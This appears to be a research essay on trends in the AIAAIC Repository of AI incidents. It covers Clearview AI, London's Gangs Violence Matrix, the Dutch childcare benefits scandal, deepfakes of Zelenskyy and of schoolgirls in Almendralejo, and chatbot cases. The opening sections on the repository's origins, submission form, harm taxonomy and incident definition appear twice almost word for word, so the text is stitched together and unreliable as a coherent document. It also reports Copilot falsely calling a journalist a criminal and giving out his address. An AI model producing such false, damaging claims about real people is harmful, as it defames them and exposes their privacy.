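# Trends in the AIAAIC Repository: facial recognition, deepfakes and generative AI

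## What the repository records and how it has grown

The AIAAIC Repository, short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is a public collection of incidents and controversies involving these technologies. Its editors compile it by hand from press coverage, court papers and research, and anyone can read it online or copy it as a spreadsheet. Academics, journalists, teachers and policymakers use it to see how these systems go wrong in practice. Its entries go back more than a decade, long enough to ask whether the controversies have changed.

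Several technologies in the repository are older than the present wave of AI. Facial recognition software matches a face in an image to a known person. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Clearview AI, which scraped millions of publicly available face images so that US police could identify strangers in photos. Predictive policing software scores people or places by expected risk of crime. Welfare algorithms decide on benefits or flag claimants for checks.

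Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video, and most current chatbots are examples of it. A deepfake is media made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Lee and colleagues recount that in January 2023 the streamer QTCinderella pleaded with her followers to stop sharing links to a site that hosted deepfake pornography of her and other women. Deepfakes overlap with generative AI, so anyone counting entries has to decide whether to treat the two as one category.

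### How an entry gets in

Charlie Pownall began the collection in June 2019. Pownall is a UK-based adviser on reputation and communications, according to the DeepAI profile *Charlie Pownall*. *AIAAIC Repository*, a page in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes the project as a private, professional effort to understand the reputational risks of AI that later became an open public-interest initiative independent of government and industry. This origin still affects what the repository contains, because someone who studies reputations looks for events that became public and caused trouble for an organisation, rather than harms that nobody noticed.

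Members of the public can propose entries through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. Submitters must give their real name, a short description, the time and place, the actual or potential impact, and the organisations that built or ran the system. They must also link to "high quality, trusted" coverage, which can be news, commentary, research, an investigation or an audit. Naming the system is optional. Editors then check each submission against a user guide. They are particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system seems to have contributed to the backlash.

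A case normally needs a published account before it can become an entry. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, including Pownall, estimated in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) that more than 1,500 incidents and issues drew on over 10,000 media, legal, research and other reports, or six or seven per entry on average. Lee and colleagues call the repository crowdsourced and "curated by journalism professionals", and the writing in the entries reflects this. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which combines the entries with records of software flaws, contrasts their news style with the engineering prose of security advisories.

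In June 2023 a working group of volunteers, eventually more than 25, started to rebuild the repository's classification of harms. Abercrombie and colleagues explain that the old scheme had become hard to manage, partly because of new harms from generative AI and emotion recognition. The new scheme has nine types of harm, from physical and psychological to environmental, divided into 69 specific harms. Annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. Between February and April 2024 the group tested the scheme by making over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, and Abercrombie and colleagues concede that this much labour may not be sustainable. The new scheme arrived in the middle of the generative AI boom, which complicates the study of trends because harm labels from before and after it are comparable only if somebody recodes the older entries.

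### Incidents, issues and the fields

The repository sorts its entries into four types: incidents, issues, systems and data. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes the repository's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" and takes the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". An issue is a public concern about a system, without a single triggering event. beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative* quotes Jeremy Singer-Vine, who cites GPT-4 as an example of a system and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photos, as an example of a dataset.

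The definition of an incident seems to have changed since then. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes a 2025 version in which the event also "causes or potentially causes harm". This wording is stricter because publicity and disruption are no longer enough, but "potentially" leaves the editors a lot of discretion. I would not expect the new wording alone to have greatly reduced the number of entries added.

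## What the repository records and how it has grown

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is a public collection of cases that its editors compile by hand from press coverage, court papers and research. Anyone can read it on a website or copy it as a spreadsheet. Academics, journalists, teachers and policymakers use it to see how these technologies go wrong in practice. Its entries go back more than a decade, long enough to examine whether the controversies have changed.

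Several of the technologies in the repository are older than the current wave of AI. Facial recognition software matches a face in an image to a known person. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Clearview AI, which scraped millions of publicly available face images to help US police identify strangers in photos. Predictive policing software scores people or places for their expected risk of crime. Welfare algorithms determine benefits or flag claimants for checks.

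Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video, and includes most current chatbots. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Lee and colleagues recount that in January 2023 the streamer QTCinderella pleaded with her followers to stop sharing links to a site that hosted deepfake pornography of her and other women. Deepfakes overlap with generative AI, so anyone counting entries has to decide whether to combine the two categories.

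### How an entry gets in

Charlie Pownall began the collection in June 2019. Pownall is a UK-based adviser on reputation and communications, according to the DeepAI profile *Charlie Pownall*, and the project grew out of that work. In *AIAAIC Repository*, a page in its catalogue of AI tools, the OECD describes a private, professional effort to understand the reputational risks of AI that later became an open public-interest initiative independent of government and industry. This origin still affects what the repository contains, because someone who studies reputations looks for events that publicly embarrassed an organisation, not for harms that nobody noticed.

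Members of the public can propose entries through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. They must give their real name, a short description, the time and place, the actual or potential impact, and the organisations that built or ran the system. They must also link to "high quality, trusted" coverage, which can be news, commentary, research, an investigation or an audit. Naming the system is optional. Editors then check each submission against a user guide. They are particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm, and in cases where secrecy about a system seems to have contributed to the backlash.

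A case normally needs a published account before it can become an entry. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid, Pownall and colleagues (2024) estimated that more than 1,500 incidents and issues rested on over 10,000 media, legal, research and other reports, an average of six or seven per entry. Lee and colleagues call the repository crowdsourced and "curated by journalism professionals". *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which combines the repository's entries with records of software flaws, contrasts the entries' news style with the engineering prose of security advisories.

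In June 2023 volunteers, eventually more than 25, began to build a new classification of harms. Abercrombie and colleagues explain that the old scheme had become hard to manage, partly because of new harms from generative AI and emotion recognition. The new scheme has nine types of harm, from physical and psychological to environmental, with 69 sub-categories, and annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. Between February and April 2024 the group tested it by making over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, an amount of work that Abercrombie and colleagues concede may not be sustainable. Because the new scheme arrived in the middle of the generative AI boom, a study of trends across that period can compare harm labels only if somebody recodes the older entries.

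### Incidents, issues and the fields

The repository has four types of entry: incidents, issues, systems and data. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes the repository's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" and takes the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". An issue is a public concern about a system, with no single triggering event. *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, a post on the research blog beSpacific, quotes Jeremy Singer-Vine, who gives GPT-4 as an example of a system and Labeled Faces in the Wild as an example of a dataset.

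The definition of an incident seems to have changed since. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes a 2025 version in which the event also "causes or potentially causes harm". This is stricter because publicity and disruption are no longer enough, but "potentially" still gives the editors a lot of discretion. The new wording alone probably did not reduce the number of incidents added by much.

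Each entry is a row in the spreadsheet, and a trend has to come from its columns. The most useful ones are these:

| Field | What it holds | Difficulty for trends |
|---|---|---|
| Type | System, incident, issue or data | Published totals do not always separate the types |
| Occurred | Year in which an incident or issue happened or first happened | A long-running problem carries its starting year |
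| Technology | Kind of technology in the system | Some labels are very broad |
| Sector | Industry or public service that the system mainly targets | The developer may belong to a different sector |
| Country | Place of origin, main extent, or both | One column mixes two kinds of geography |
| Issue(s) | Topics of concern, such as privacy | Editors do not label every relevant entry |

The repository uses "issue" both for a type of entry, as distinct from an incident, and for the topics an entry raises. Filtering for "privacy issues" uses the topic column, so the results will include many incidents. Dates are also easy to confuse, because the website arranges entries by the year editors added them, according to the repository's own description in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, while the "Occurred" column gives the date of the event.

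The repository's technology column is too imprecise to trace a move from facial recognition to generative AI on its own, so a reliable count requires reading the entries. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, printed the technology type beside several entries from 2022. A fake video of President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian troops to surrender was labelled "deepfake". The London police's Gangs Violence Matrix, which ranked supposed gang members by risk, was listed under "information retrieval", and the image generator Midjourney under "other AI". Searching only that column for predictive policing or generative AI would have missed both of these entries.

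Topic labels also contain errors. In the copy that Lee and colleagues took in August 2023, 364 of 1,049 cases had a privacy label. The researchers drew 69 of the remaining 685 at random and found a privacy risk in 11 of them, or 16 per cent. If that rate held for all 685, roughly 110 cases lacked a label they should have had. The team also read all 364 labelled cases and excluded 54 that did not belong, leaving 310. These errors would matter less if they stayed constant over time, but nobody has shown that they do.

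The repository's columns have changed. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison of three incident databases, listed a single "operator" field. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that by September 2024 there were separate columns for the organisation that deploys a system and the one that develops it. Access to data on harms required a premium membership, so users of the free spreadsheet had to infer harm from the topic labels and the linked descriptions.

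Agarwal and Nene also object to the repository's breadth. They argue that entries on smog from the gas turbines of an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre in Mekaguda are not AI incidents, since no AI application caused the damage. They also have doubts about including a copyright lawsuit over the training of OpenAI's models. The objection is fair if the aim is to study system failures, but these entries seem legitimate in a collection of controversies. They do affect the trend, because the growing AI industry generates disputes over land, power and training data that have no close counterpart among complaints about police face-matching software.

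### The totals

The best-known figure for the repository's growth comes from the 2023 AI Index, in which Ngo reported 260 new incidents and controversies in 2021. That was 26 times the number for 2012, which implies about 10 that year. The chart stopped at 2021 because the editors had not finished vetting the submissions for 2022. Ngo attributed the rise to wider use of AI and growing awareness of its misuse, and warned that older incidents may be underreported. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) records that the AI Index has since taken its series from the separate AI Incident Database. Its later numbers therefore do not continue the earlier series.

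Researchers who used the repository have left a trail of running totals:

| Date | Entries held | Description in the source | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 850 | examples | Turri and Dzombak |
| 16 August 2023 | 1,049 | cases | Lee and colleagues |
| Mid-2024 | over 1,500 | incidents and issues | Abercrombie and colleagues |
| September 2024 | 1,420 | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues | Agarwal and Nene |

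The total appears to fall during 2024, which suggests that the sources did not all count the same things, and some may have included systems and datasets. Entry numbers in the examples that Agarwal and Nene cite had already passed 1,700, well above the count of incidents and issues. No later total seems to have been published. Researchers were still using the repository in 2026, but the 342 incidents in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* are only those that fitted the paper's labels.

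The repository's monthly rate of entries rose by a little under 40 per cent between 2021 and the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had risen 26-fold between 2012 and 2021. For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, researchers downloaded the repository's 622 reports for 2023 and 2024 on 23 September 2024. That is about 30 a month over not quite 21 months, compared with about 22 a month for the 260 entries for 2021.

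Those two periods differ in length, which exaggerates the slowdown. Growth still slowed when converted to a yearly rate, from about 44 per cent in the earlier period to about 15 per cent in the later one, measured from the middle of 2021 to the middle of the download's date range.

The comparison is still rough. The 622 reports are dated by when the events occurred, in 2023 or 2024, whereas Ngo described the 2021 figure as newly reported cases and noted that some of the 2022 examples had begun in earlier years. A copy from September 2024 can include few of that summer's cases that editors were still checking, so 30 a month is probably too low. The 2021 figure comes from a 2022 copy and may also have grown since, but that copy was at least made after the year had ended. Any widening of scope, to data centres for instance, would raise the later rate even if AI systems caused trouble no more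 often than before.

The running totals are also hard to reconcile. The repository apparently gained 371 entries between August 2023 and September 2024. If so, at least 251 of the 622 must already have been there in August 2023. Yet by then the total had risen by fewer than 200 since Turri and Dzombak's 2022 count. Either the counts cover different types of entry, or editors removed and merged some entries between counts.

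If growth had continued at 44 per cent a year, the repository would have held about 1,060 entries for the period of the download, some 440 more than it did. Late additions on that scale are possible but would be surprising. The early figures are less reliable because Pownall started the repository in 2019. Entries for 2012 to 2018 were therefore added afterwards, and old controversies are harder to find than new ones. Even so, the true 2012 figure would have to be around 75, not 10, for growth before 2021 to have been as slow as growth after it.

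Most of the growth in the yearly number of entries came before ChatGPT was released, when generative AI was a small part of public life. Any large change since 2022 has to be in what the entries are about.

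## Facial recognition, predictive policing and welfare algorithms in the earlier records

Before ChatGPT, some of the largest controversies over algorithms were about systems that police forces and government agencies used on the public. Clearview AI's face search, London's Gangs Violence Matrix and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are among the best documented. Lee and colleagues included Clearview in their sample of AIAAIC Repository entries, and Ngo listed the Matrix among the repository's examples from 2022. The Dutch scandal is in the separate AI Incident Database and may well be in the AIAAIC Repository too, but this is unconfirmed.

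### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, and the software returns other photos of that person found online, such as on a Venmo account or a university website. The founders, Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, hired engineers to write the program that scraped the photos. According to a history of the company from Moritz College of Law (2023), the sources included Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Instagram, Venmo, and news, job and education sites.

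The company did not ask the people in the photos for permission, and few of them could have known it had their pictures. Most of the public learned of the company in January 2020, when Kashmir Hill wrote about it in the *New York Times*. Early reports put the collection at about three billion photos. It had grown to 20 billion by March 2022 and more than 40 billion by late 2023.

BuzzFeed News then investigated who was using Clearview AI. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021), a brief from an association of privacy professionals, reports that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 US agencies had run searches, often without public oversight. The agencies included state health care organisations and public schools. Managers were often unaware that their staff used the tool, and some staff had looked up protesters, friends and relatives. A year later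 the company had 3,100 US law enforcement clients, including the FBI, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20B facial images* (2022).

Most of the complaints were about surveillance, but the software also made mistakes. The OECD's *Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest* (2023) describes how Louisiana police using facial recognition wrongly identified Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, as a thief. Reid spent nearly a week in jail, though he had never been to Louisiana. The AI Incident Database's *Clearview AI* page lists the company as the developer in that case.

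The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called an accuracy study published by Clearview "absurd". The ACLU had earlier used Amazon's software to compare members of the US Congress with a set of arrest photos, and got 28 false matches. According to press extracts in the AI Incident Database, Clearview apparently searched for lawmakers in its own collection, which it said contained their pictures, and that is a much easier test to pass. Wrongful arrests are a particular danger when the real culprit is not in the database and the software returns the nearest lookalike. Police could have learned little from Clearview's test about how often that happens.

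In December 2021, regulators in France and Quebec ordered Clearview AI to stop collecting images of faces without consent (OECD, *French and Quebec Regulators Order Clearview AI to Cease Unlawful Facial Recognition*, 2021). Italy's regulator fined the company €20 million a few months later, and the Dutch regulator fined it $33.7 million in September 2024. These actions seem to have had little effect. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, attributes Clearview's failure to comply with European fines to its having no office or assets in the EU. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint instead (OECD, *Clearview AI Faces Criminal Complaint in Europe for Illegal Facial Recognition Practices*, 2025).

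A dispute this long makes cases harder to count. The AI Incident Database has one record for the original scraping, another for the Dutch fine and a third for the Finnish police, whose officers ran about 120 searches during a free trial. Each is reasonable to record, but the count rises even though no new system has appeared.

### The Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police created the Matrix in response to the 2011 riots and began using it in early 2012, according to Amnesty International's *Inside the matrix* (2018). A post on the blog routineactivity explains that police scored the suspected gang members on the list using crime records and intelligence reports, then ranked them green, amber or red. Ngo describes the police as using AI tools for the ranking, but a fairly simple formula would also fit the blog's account. Even then, the Matrix would belong in a repository that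 covers algorithms and automation as well as AI.

The list affected people well beyond their dealings with the police. The Metropolitan Police shared it with partners that could include local councils, the probation service, and health and education bodies. Amnesty International UK describes a young man who lost his college place after the college found out that police had listed him. A family whose son had been dead for more than a year received a letter threatening eviction unless he gave up his gang involvement.

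Amnesty brought the Matrix to wide attention in May 2018, six years after it began. *MPS Gangs Matrix is 'counterproductive and racially discriminatory'* (Lander, 2018) reported that 78 per cent of the people listed were black, compared with 27 per cent of those responsible for serious youth violence. These populations are not quite the same, since someone can be violent without belonging to a gang, but gang membership would have to differ enormously between ethnic groups to explain so large a gap. Amnesty also found that officers had set up fake social media accounts to watch people online, in at least one case without the required authorisation.

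The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, took enforcement action that November (WiredGov, *Information Commissioner’s investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service’s Gangs Matrix*, 2018). Police then removed many people with a green rank. The office of the Mayor of London found that most of them had faced no charges in the six months before removal or the six months after, and took this as evidence that removing them was right. The finding is also a reason to question why police had listed them.

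The force promised a complete redesign in October 2022 and scrapped the Matrix in February 2024. Jacques (2024), in *MPS to decommission Gangs Violence Matrix*, reported that the police would rely on the Violence Harm Assessment, a scoring tool they already had that covers violent people generally instead of gangs. StopWatch, a group that campaigns on policing, warns in its guide *The gangs matrix* that police still do not tell people they are on the new list.

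The AI Index lists the Matrix under February 2022, ten years after police started using it and almost four years after Amnesty's report. A chart based on the Index's dates would put the Matrix in the same year as the first wave of image generators.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Lower-income parents in the Netherlands can claim part of their daycare costs back from the state. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag claims that might be fraudulent, according to *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on the damage that failed AI systems leave behind. The system treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains.

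Families the authority accused had to repay everything. The average demand was between €27,500 and €30,000, and parents could not pay in instalments. According to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database, one student with three children under six received a bill for more than €100,000 and spent nine years in the dispute. A Vice article in the same database puts the number of innocent families at 26,000. *AI Debris* adds that youth protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances, which it treats as a secondary effect of the families' financial and administrative troubles. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* reports that couples separated and that some parents died by suicide.

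The algorithm was only part of the cause. An analysis from the University of Antwerp distinguishes it from an earlier tool that looked for mistakes in claims. That tool was extremely accurate, but the law had zero tolerance for mistakes, so accurate detection produced the first large group of victims. The authority later added the machine-learning risk score, which selected recipients for officials to audit. If the analysis is right, a fairer or more accurate risk score would have spared some families but would not have helped many others.

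The use of the self-learning algorithm became public in 2019. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020, which DutchNews.nl reported under the headline *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned the next month. Later in 2021, Amnesty International complained that the Netherlands had not learned enough from the affair.

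The closest confirmed entry in the repository is an Argentine system from 2018. Lee and colleagues report that the government used a model to predict teenage pregnancy in low-income areas from a girl's first name, last name and address. They do not describe it as deciding anyone's benefits, but it also sorted poor people by risk using very little information.

### What the cases share

In all three cases, an institution ran the system and other people bore the consequences. Londoners did not ask to be given a gang score, and the people whose photos Clearview collected were not its customers. Dutch parents applied for a benefit, but they did not choose to have software rate them as possible fraudsters. Complaints about Clearview concerned surveillance, those about the Matrix concerned surveillance and racial bias, and those about the Dutch system concerned bias and false accusations.

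People who do not know about a system cannot easily complain about it, which is probably why journalists, campaigners and politicians exposed so many of these systems. Pi and colleagues similarly found that public-interest groups often take up harms that are spread thinly or hard to trace to one victim. The gap between first use and exposure was about six years for both the Matrix and the Dutch algorithm, and two and a half years for Clearview, which the AI Incident Database dates to June 2017. If those gaps are typical, many of the institutional systems that agencies introduced in 2023 or 2024 have yet to cause a public controversy, and the repository will undercount them for those years.

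### What the coded samples show

Two research teams have sorted many of the repository's older entries by the kind of problem. Lee and colleagues rejected 54 entries labelled as privacy cases because 21 involved no AI and 33 were about something other than users' privacy, such as bias, inaccuracy or copyright. They added 11 cases found among unlabelled entries, which gave them 321 to study.

The team sorted these using an adapted version of a list of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove drew up in 2006. They added one category, physiognomy, for software that supposedly reads character, emotion or sexual orientation from a face or voice. Two people coded 65 of the entries independently and agreed closely. One entry can fall into several categories, so the shares below overlap.

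| Category | Entries | Share of 321 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 150 | 47% | Police platform in Xinjiang that combined camera footage with bank and health records |
| Identification | 124 | 39% | Cameras that recognised customers in an electric car maker's shops |
| Aggregation | 49 | 15% | UK project to predict who would commit or suffer gun and knife crime |
| Physiognomy | 27 | 8% | Model that claimed to tell gay from straight people by their photos |
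| Distortion | 20 | 6% | Cloned celebrity voices making racist remarks |
| Exposure through generated or altered media | 10 | 3% | Deepfake pornography |

Distortion and generated exposure together account for at most 30 entries, or 9 per cent. So as of August 2023, privacy cases in the repository were mostly about watching and identifying people, and deepfakes were a small minority. The difference is too large for a few coding errors to reverse.

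The identification category also covers voices and other biometrics, and Lee and colleagues do not say how many of its 124 entries involved faces. If all of them did, they would make up 12 per cent of the 1,049 entries then in the repository. The real share of facial recognition entries could be lower, because some of the 124 may not involve faces, or higher, because complaints about biased or inaccurate face matching may have no privacy label. The sample pools cases from 2012 to 2023 without a breakdown by year, so it cannot show whether or when facial recognition peaked.

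In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied systems that do not work. They started with over 800 entries from the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which technology presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven caused harm by failing. They grouped the failures into four kinds: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

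Raji and colleagues list predictive policing under "impossible tasks". They argue that accurate data on when and where crimes happen does not exist and never will, because victims report some crimes more than others and police find more crime where they look for it. I think "impossible" is too strong for some crimes, such as car theft, which victims report quite reliably. Raji and colleagues also say only that many such tools are "arguably" impossible. The objection is much stronger for a tool like the Matrix, whose scores depended partly on police intelligence.

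Facial recognition often fails because of how people use it. Raji and colleagues cite records showing that Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photos in almost half of their searches in one year. The paper's welfare examples involve missing safeguards as much as bad models. Idaho used historical records to build a formula for setting disability assistance, but the records were so poor that the state had to throw out two thirds of them. The officials who heard appeals felt they had no authority to question the formula's results. In Michigan, software falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud.

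These examples may not be repository entries at all, because Raji and colleagues chose them from the press and academic literature after building their categories. They also do not say how many of the 283 cases involved each technology. They selected cases for failure, while Lee and colleagues selected them for privacy. A face search that finds the right person without consent would count only as a privacy case, and a biased benefits formula might count only as a failure. Adding the samples together would double-count some entries and miss others.

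Neither sample can show how common harm from facial recognition was in the world. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts combine how often people report harm, how widely a system is used and how often it goes wrong when used. Counts also ignore scale, since a scandal that ruined thousands of families and a single fake video can each be one entry.

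### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The older kind of controversy has continued alongside generative AI. In 2025 a weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the AIAAIC Repository for the case, one of 1,331 incidents involving children that it covers. The paper treats the software's mistake as ordinary and blames the severity of the incident on the procedure, which had no step for a person to confirm the threat before an armed response. The detector looked for objects instead of faces, but the student, like the people on the Matrix, had no choice about being assessed.

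Wrongful arrests after face matches also continue to come to light. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* identified at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The total is unknown because few rules require police to disclose their use of the software. Some of these arrests were several years old. Christopher Gatlin of Missouri, whom the software misidentified in December 2020, spent more than 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, according to the AI Incident Database.

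More cases followed in 2026. British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest in UK* (2026). Police could match his face because they had kept an earlier mugshot. The OECD's *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Match* (2026) describes Robert Dillon, whom police connected to a child-luring case more than 300 miles from his home. Dillon is suing several police agencies.

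São Paulo gives a better idea of the possible scale of mistaken arrests. Its police use 40,000 cameras to look for fugitives. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026) reports thousands of arrests and says over 8 per cent of the people detained were later released because of identification errors. Even 2,000 arrests would mean more than 160 people misidentified in one city, compared with the eight the *Post* could find in the entire United States.

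These arrests come from the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, so they are evidence that the harm continues, but not that the AIAAIC Repository still records it at the same rate. The OECD's summaries are machine-written from news reports, and the dates are when the coverage appeared, which can be well after the arrest.

Governments, meanwhile, are expanding the technology. In April 2026, the High Court in London upheld the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition despite a challenge that cited misidentification and possible racial bias, according to the OECD's *UK Court Upholds Police Use of AI Facial Recognition* (2026). The British government is also developing a map to predict where violent crime will happen. The OECD's *UK Government Launches AI-Powered Crime Prediction Initiative* (2025) classes it as a hazard because it had not yet harmed anyone. Under the AIAAIC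 Repository's definitions, public concern about the map could be enough to make it an issue before police use it.

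## Deepfakes, chatbots and other generative AI since 2022

Controversies over generative AI usually begin with something people can see or read, such as a fake video or a chatbot's false answer. Six cases from 2022 to 2024 illustrate the range, and at least four of them are in the AIAAIC Repository. Ngo lists entries on a fake video of President Zelenskyy and a dispute over the image generator Midjourney. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* cites entries on a fake explosion near the Pentagon and a journalist whom Microsoft's Copilot accused of crimes. The other two cases, fake nude images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo and the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, have not been confirmed as repository entries. Jiao and colleagues analyse both, but only 141 of their 1,331 incidents came from the repository.

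### Fake videos and images

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian news website in which Zelenskyy appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was about a minute long and also spread on social media. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Ukrainian officials had been warning of such a fake for weeks, and that nobody yet knew who had made it. The video was of poor quality, and Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, thought it barely deserved to be called a deepfake, but they quoted experts who expected later fakes to be better.

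The Pentagon image appeared on Twitter on the morning of 22 May 2023 with a false report of an explosion. The Pentagon's protection agency and the local fire department jointly denied the report, according to Michigan Public (2023). Share prices dipped for about ten minutes, according to AFP's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023), and *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* puts the fall at 0.26 per cent. News reports at the time called the image only "apparently" AI-generated. The repository's entry calls it a deepfake even though it did not show a real person doing anything, so whether it belongs in a count of deepfakes depends on the definition.

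The Almendralejo case did much more lasting harm. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, a town in southern Spain, put photos of girls through ClothOff, an app that generates fake nudes, and shared the results in messaging groups. Most of the original photos came from the girls' social media accounts. Business Insider reported that there were more than 20 victims, aged 11 to 17, and that the images had spread in at least four of the town's five middle schools. *The Almendralejo case* (Rodriguez Martinez and Rosado, 2023) described it as one of the first examples of such harassment in the world.

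Jiao and colleagues point out that the girls had never used the app. Account-level parental controls and other measures that protect an app's own users would therefore not have helped them. To protect them, the app would have needed to block requests for the images or check that the person in the photo had consented.

In June 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz found 15 minors responsible for 20 counts of degrading treatment. One of the minors also received a €2,000 fine, according to the OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025). Neither the ruling nor the fine penalised the app's operator.

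The repository contains cases similar to the one in Almendralejo, even if that case itself is missing. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* cites entries on fake nude images of students at Westfield High School in October 2023 and in Beverly Hills in February 2024.

### Chatbots

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on court cases for years, typed his name and location into Copilot to see how it would present his articles. The chatbot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Bernklau had covered other people's trials for these crimes.

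A language model produces text from statistical associations between words, and Bernklau's byline had often appeared next to descriptions of serious crimes. Copilot seems to have turned this association into a false biography. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* that Copilot also gave out his address and phone number.

Such errors are hard to correct because the model has no single file on Bernklau that Microsoft could edit. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* cites the case as an example of false information that came back after the developer tried to remove it. The researchers found five such incidents.

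The Character.AI case is more serious, and its cause is harder to establish. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, at 14, after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a fictional character. JURIST notes that he had been struggling with his mental health. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in a Florida federal court that October. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

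Because of the settlement, a court is unlikely to decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826* describes the chatbot's influence as alleged, which seems accurate.

Jiao and colleagues attribute the case mainly to a design that encouraged reliance or misled the user by seeming human. They argue that a long conversation can do harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule, so a filter that checks messages one at a time could miss the danger. They recommend testing whole sessions and requiring chatbots to escalate signs of a crisis.

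Hundreds of people have since contacted Meetali Jain, the lawyer behind the first wrongful death cases against generative AI companies. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), they blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency. Most of these claims remain untested in court, and few are likely to have had the press coverage that a repository entry normally requires.

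### Disputes over how models are made

The Midjourney entry, from September 2022, is about how the model was trained. Midjourney turns written descriptions into images and was trained on images that people had made. Ngo reports complaints that the company did not acknowledge where those images came from and might not have had permission to use millions of them. Artists also feared that the generator would take work away from them.

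These complaints do not depend on anyone misusing Midjourney. No single event triggered them either, so under the repository's definitions the case looks more like an issue than an incident.

Ngo notes that two other image generators released in 2022, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, drew similar criticism, and chose Midjourney only for brevity. Editors could reasonably make one entry for the practice of training models on other people's work, or one for each company that does it. Many companies do, so the choice affects the trends.

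### The 202-incident study

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* gives the most detailed picture of the repository's entries from 2023 and 2024. The researchers downloaded 622 reports and selected 126 labelled "privacy" and 84 labelled "ethical". They removed 11 duplicates and three reports that described no verified harm, risk or public concern. They also added six reports that appeared before they finished on 1 November 2024, for a total of 202.

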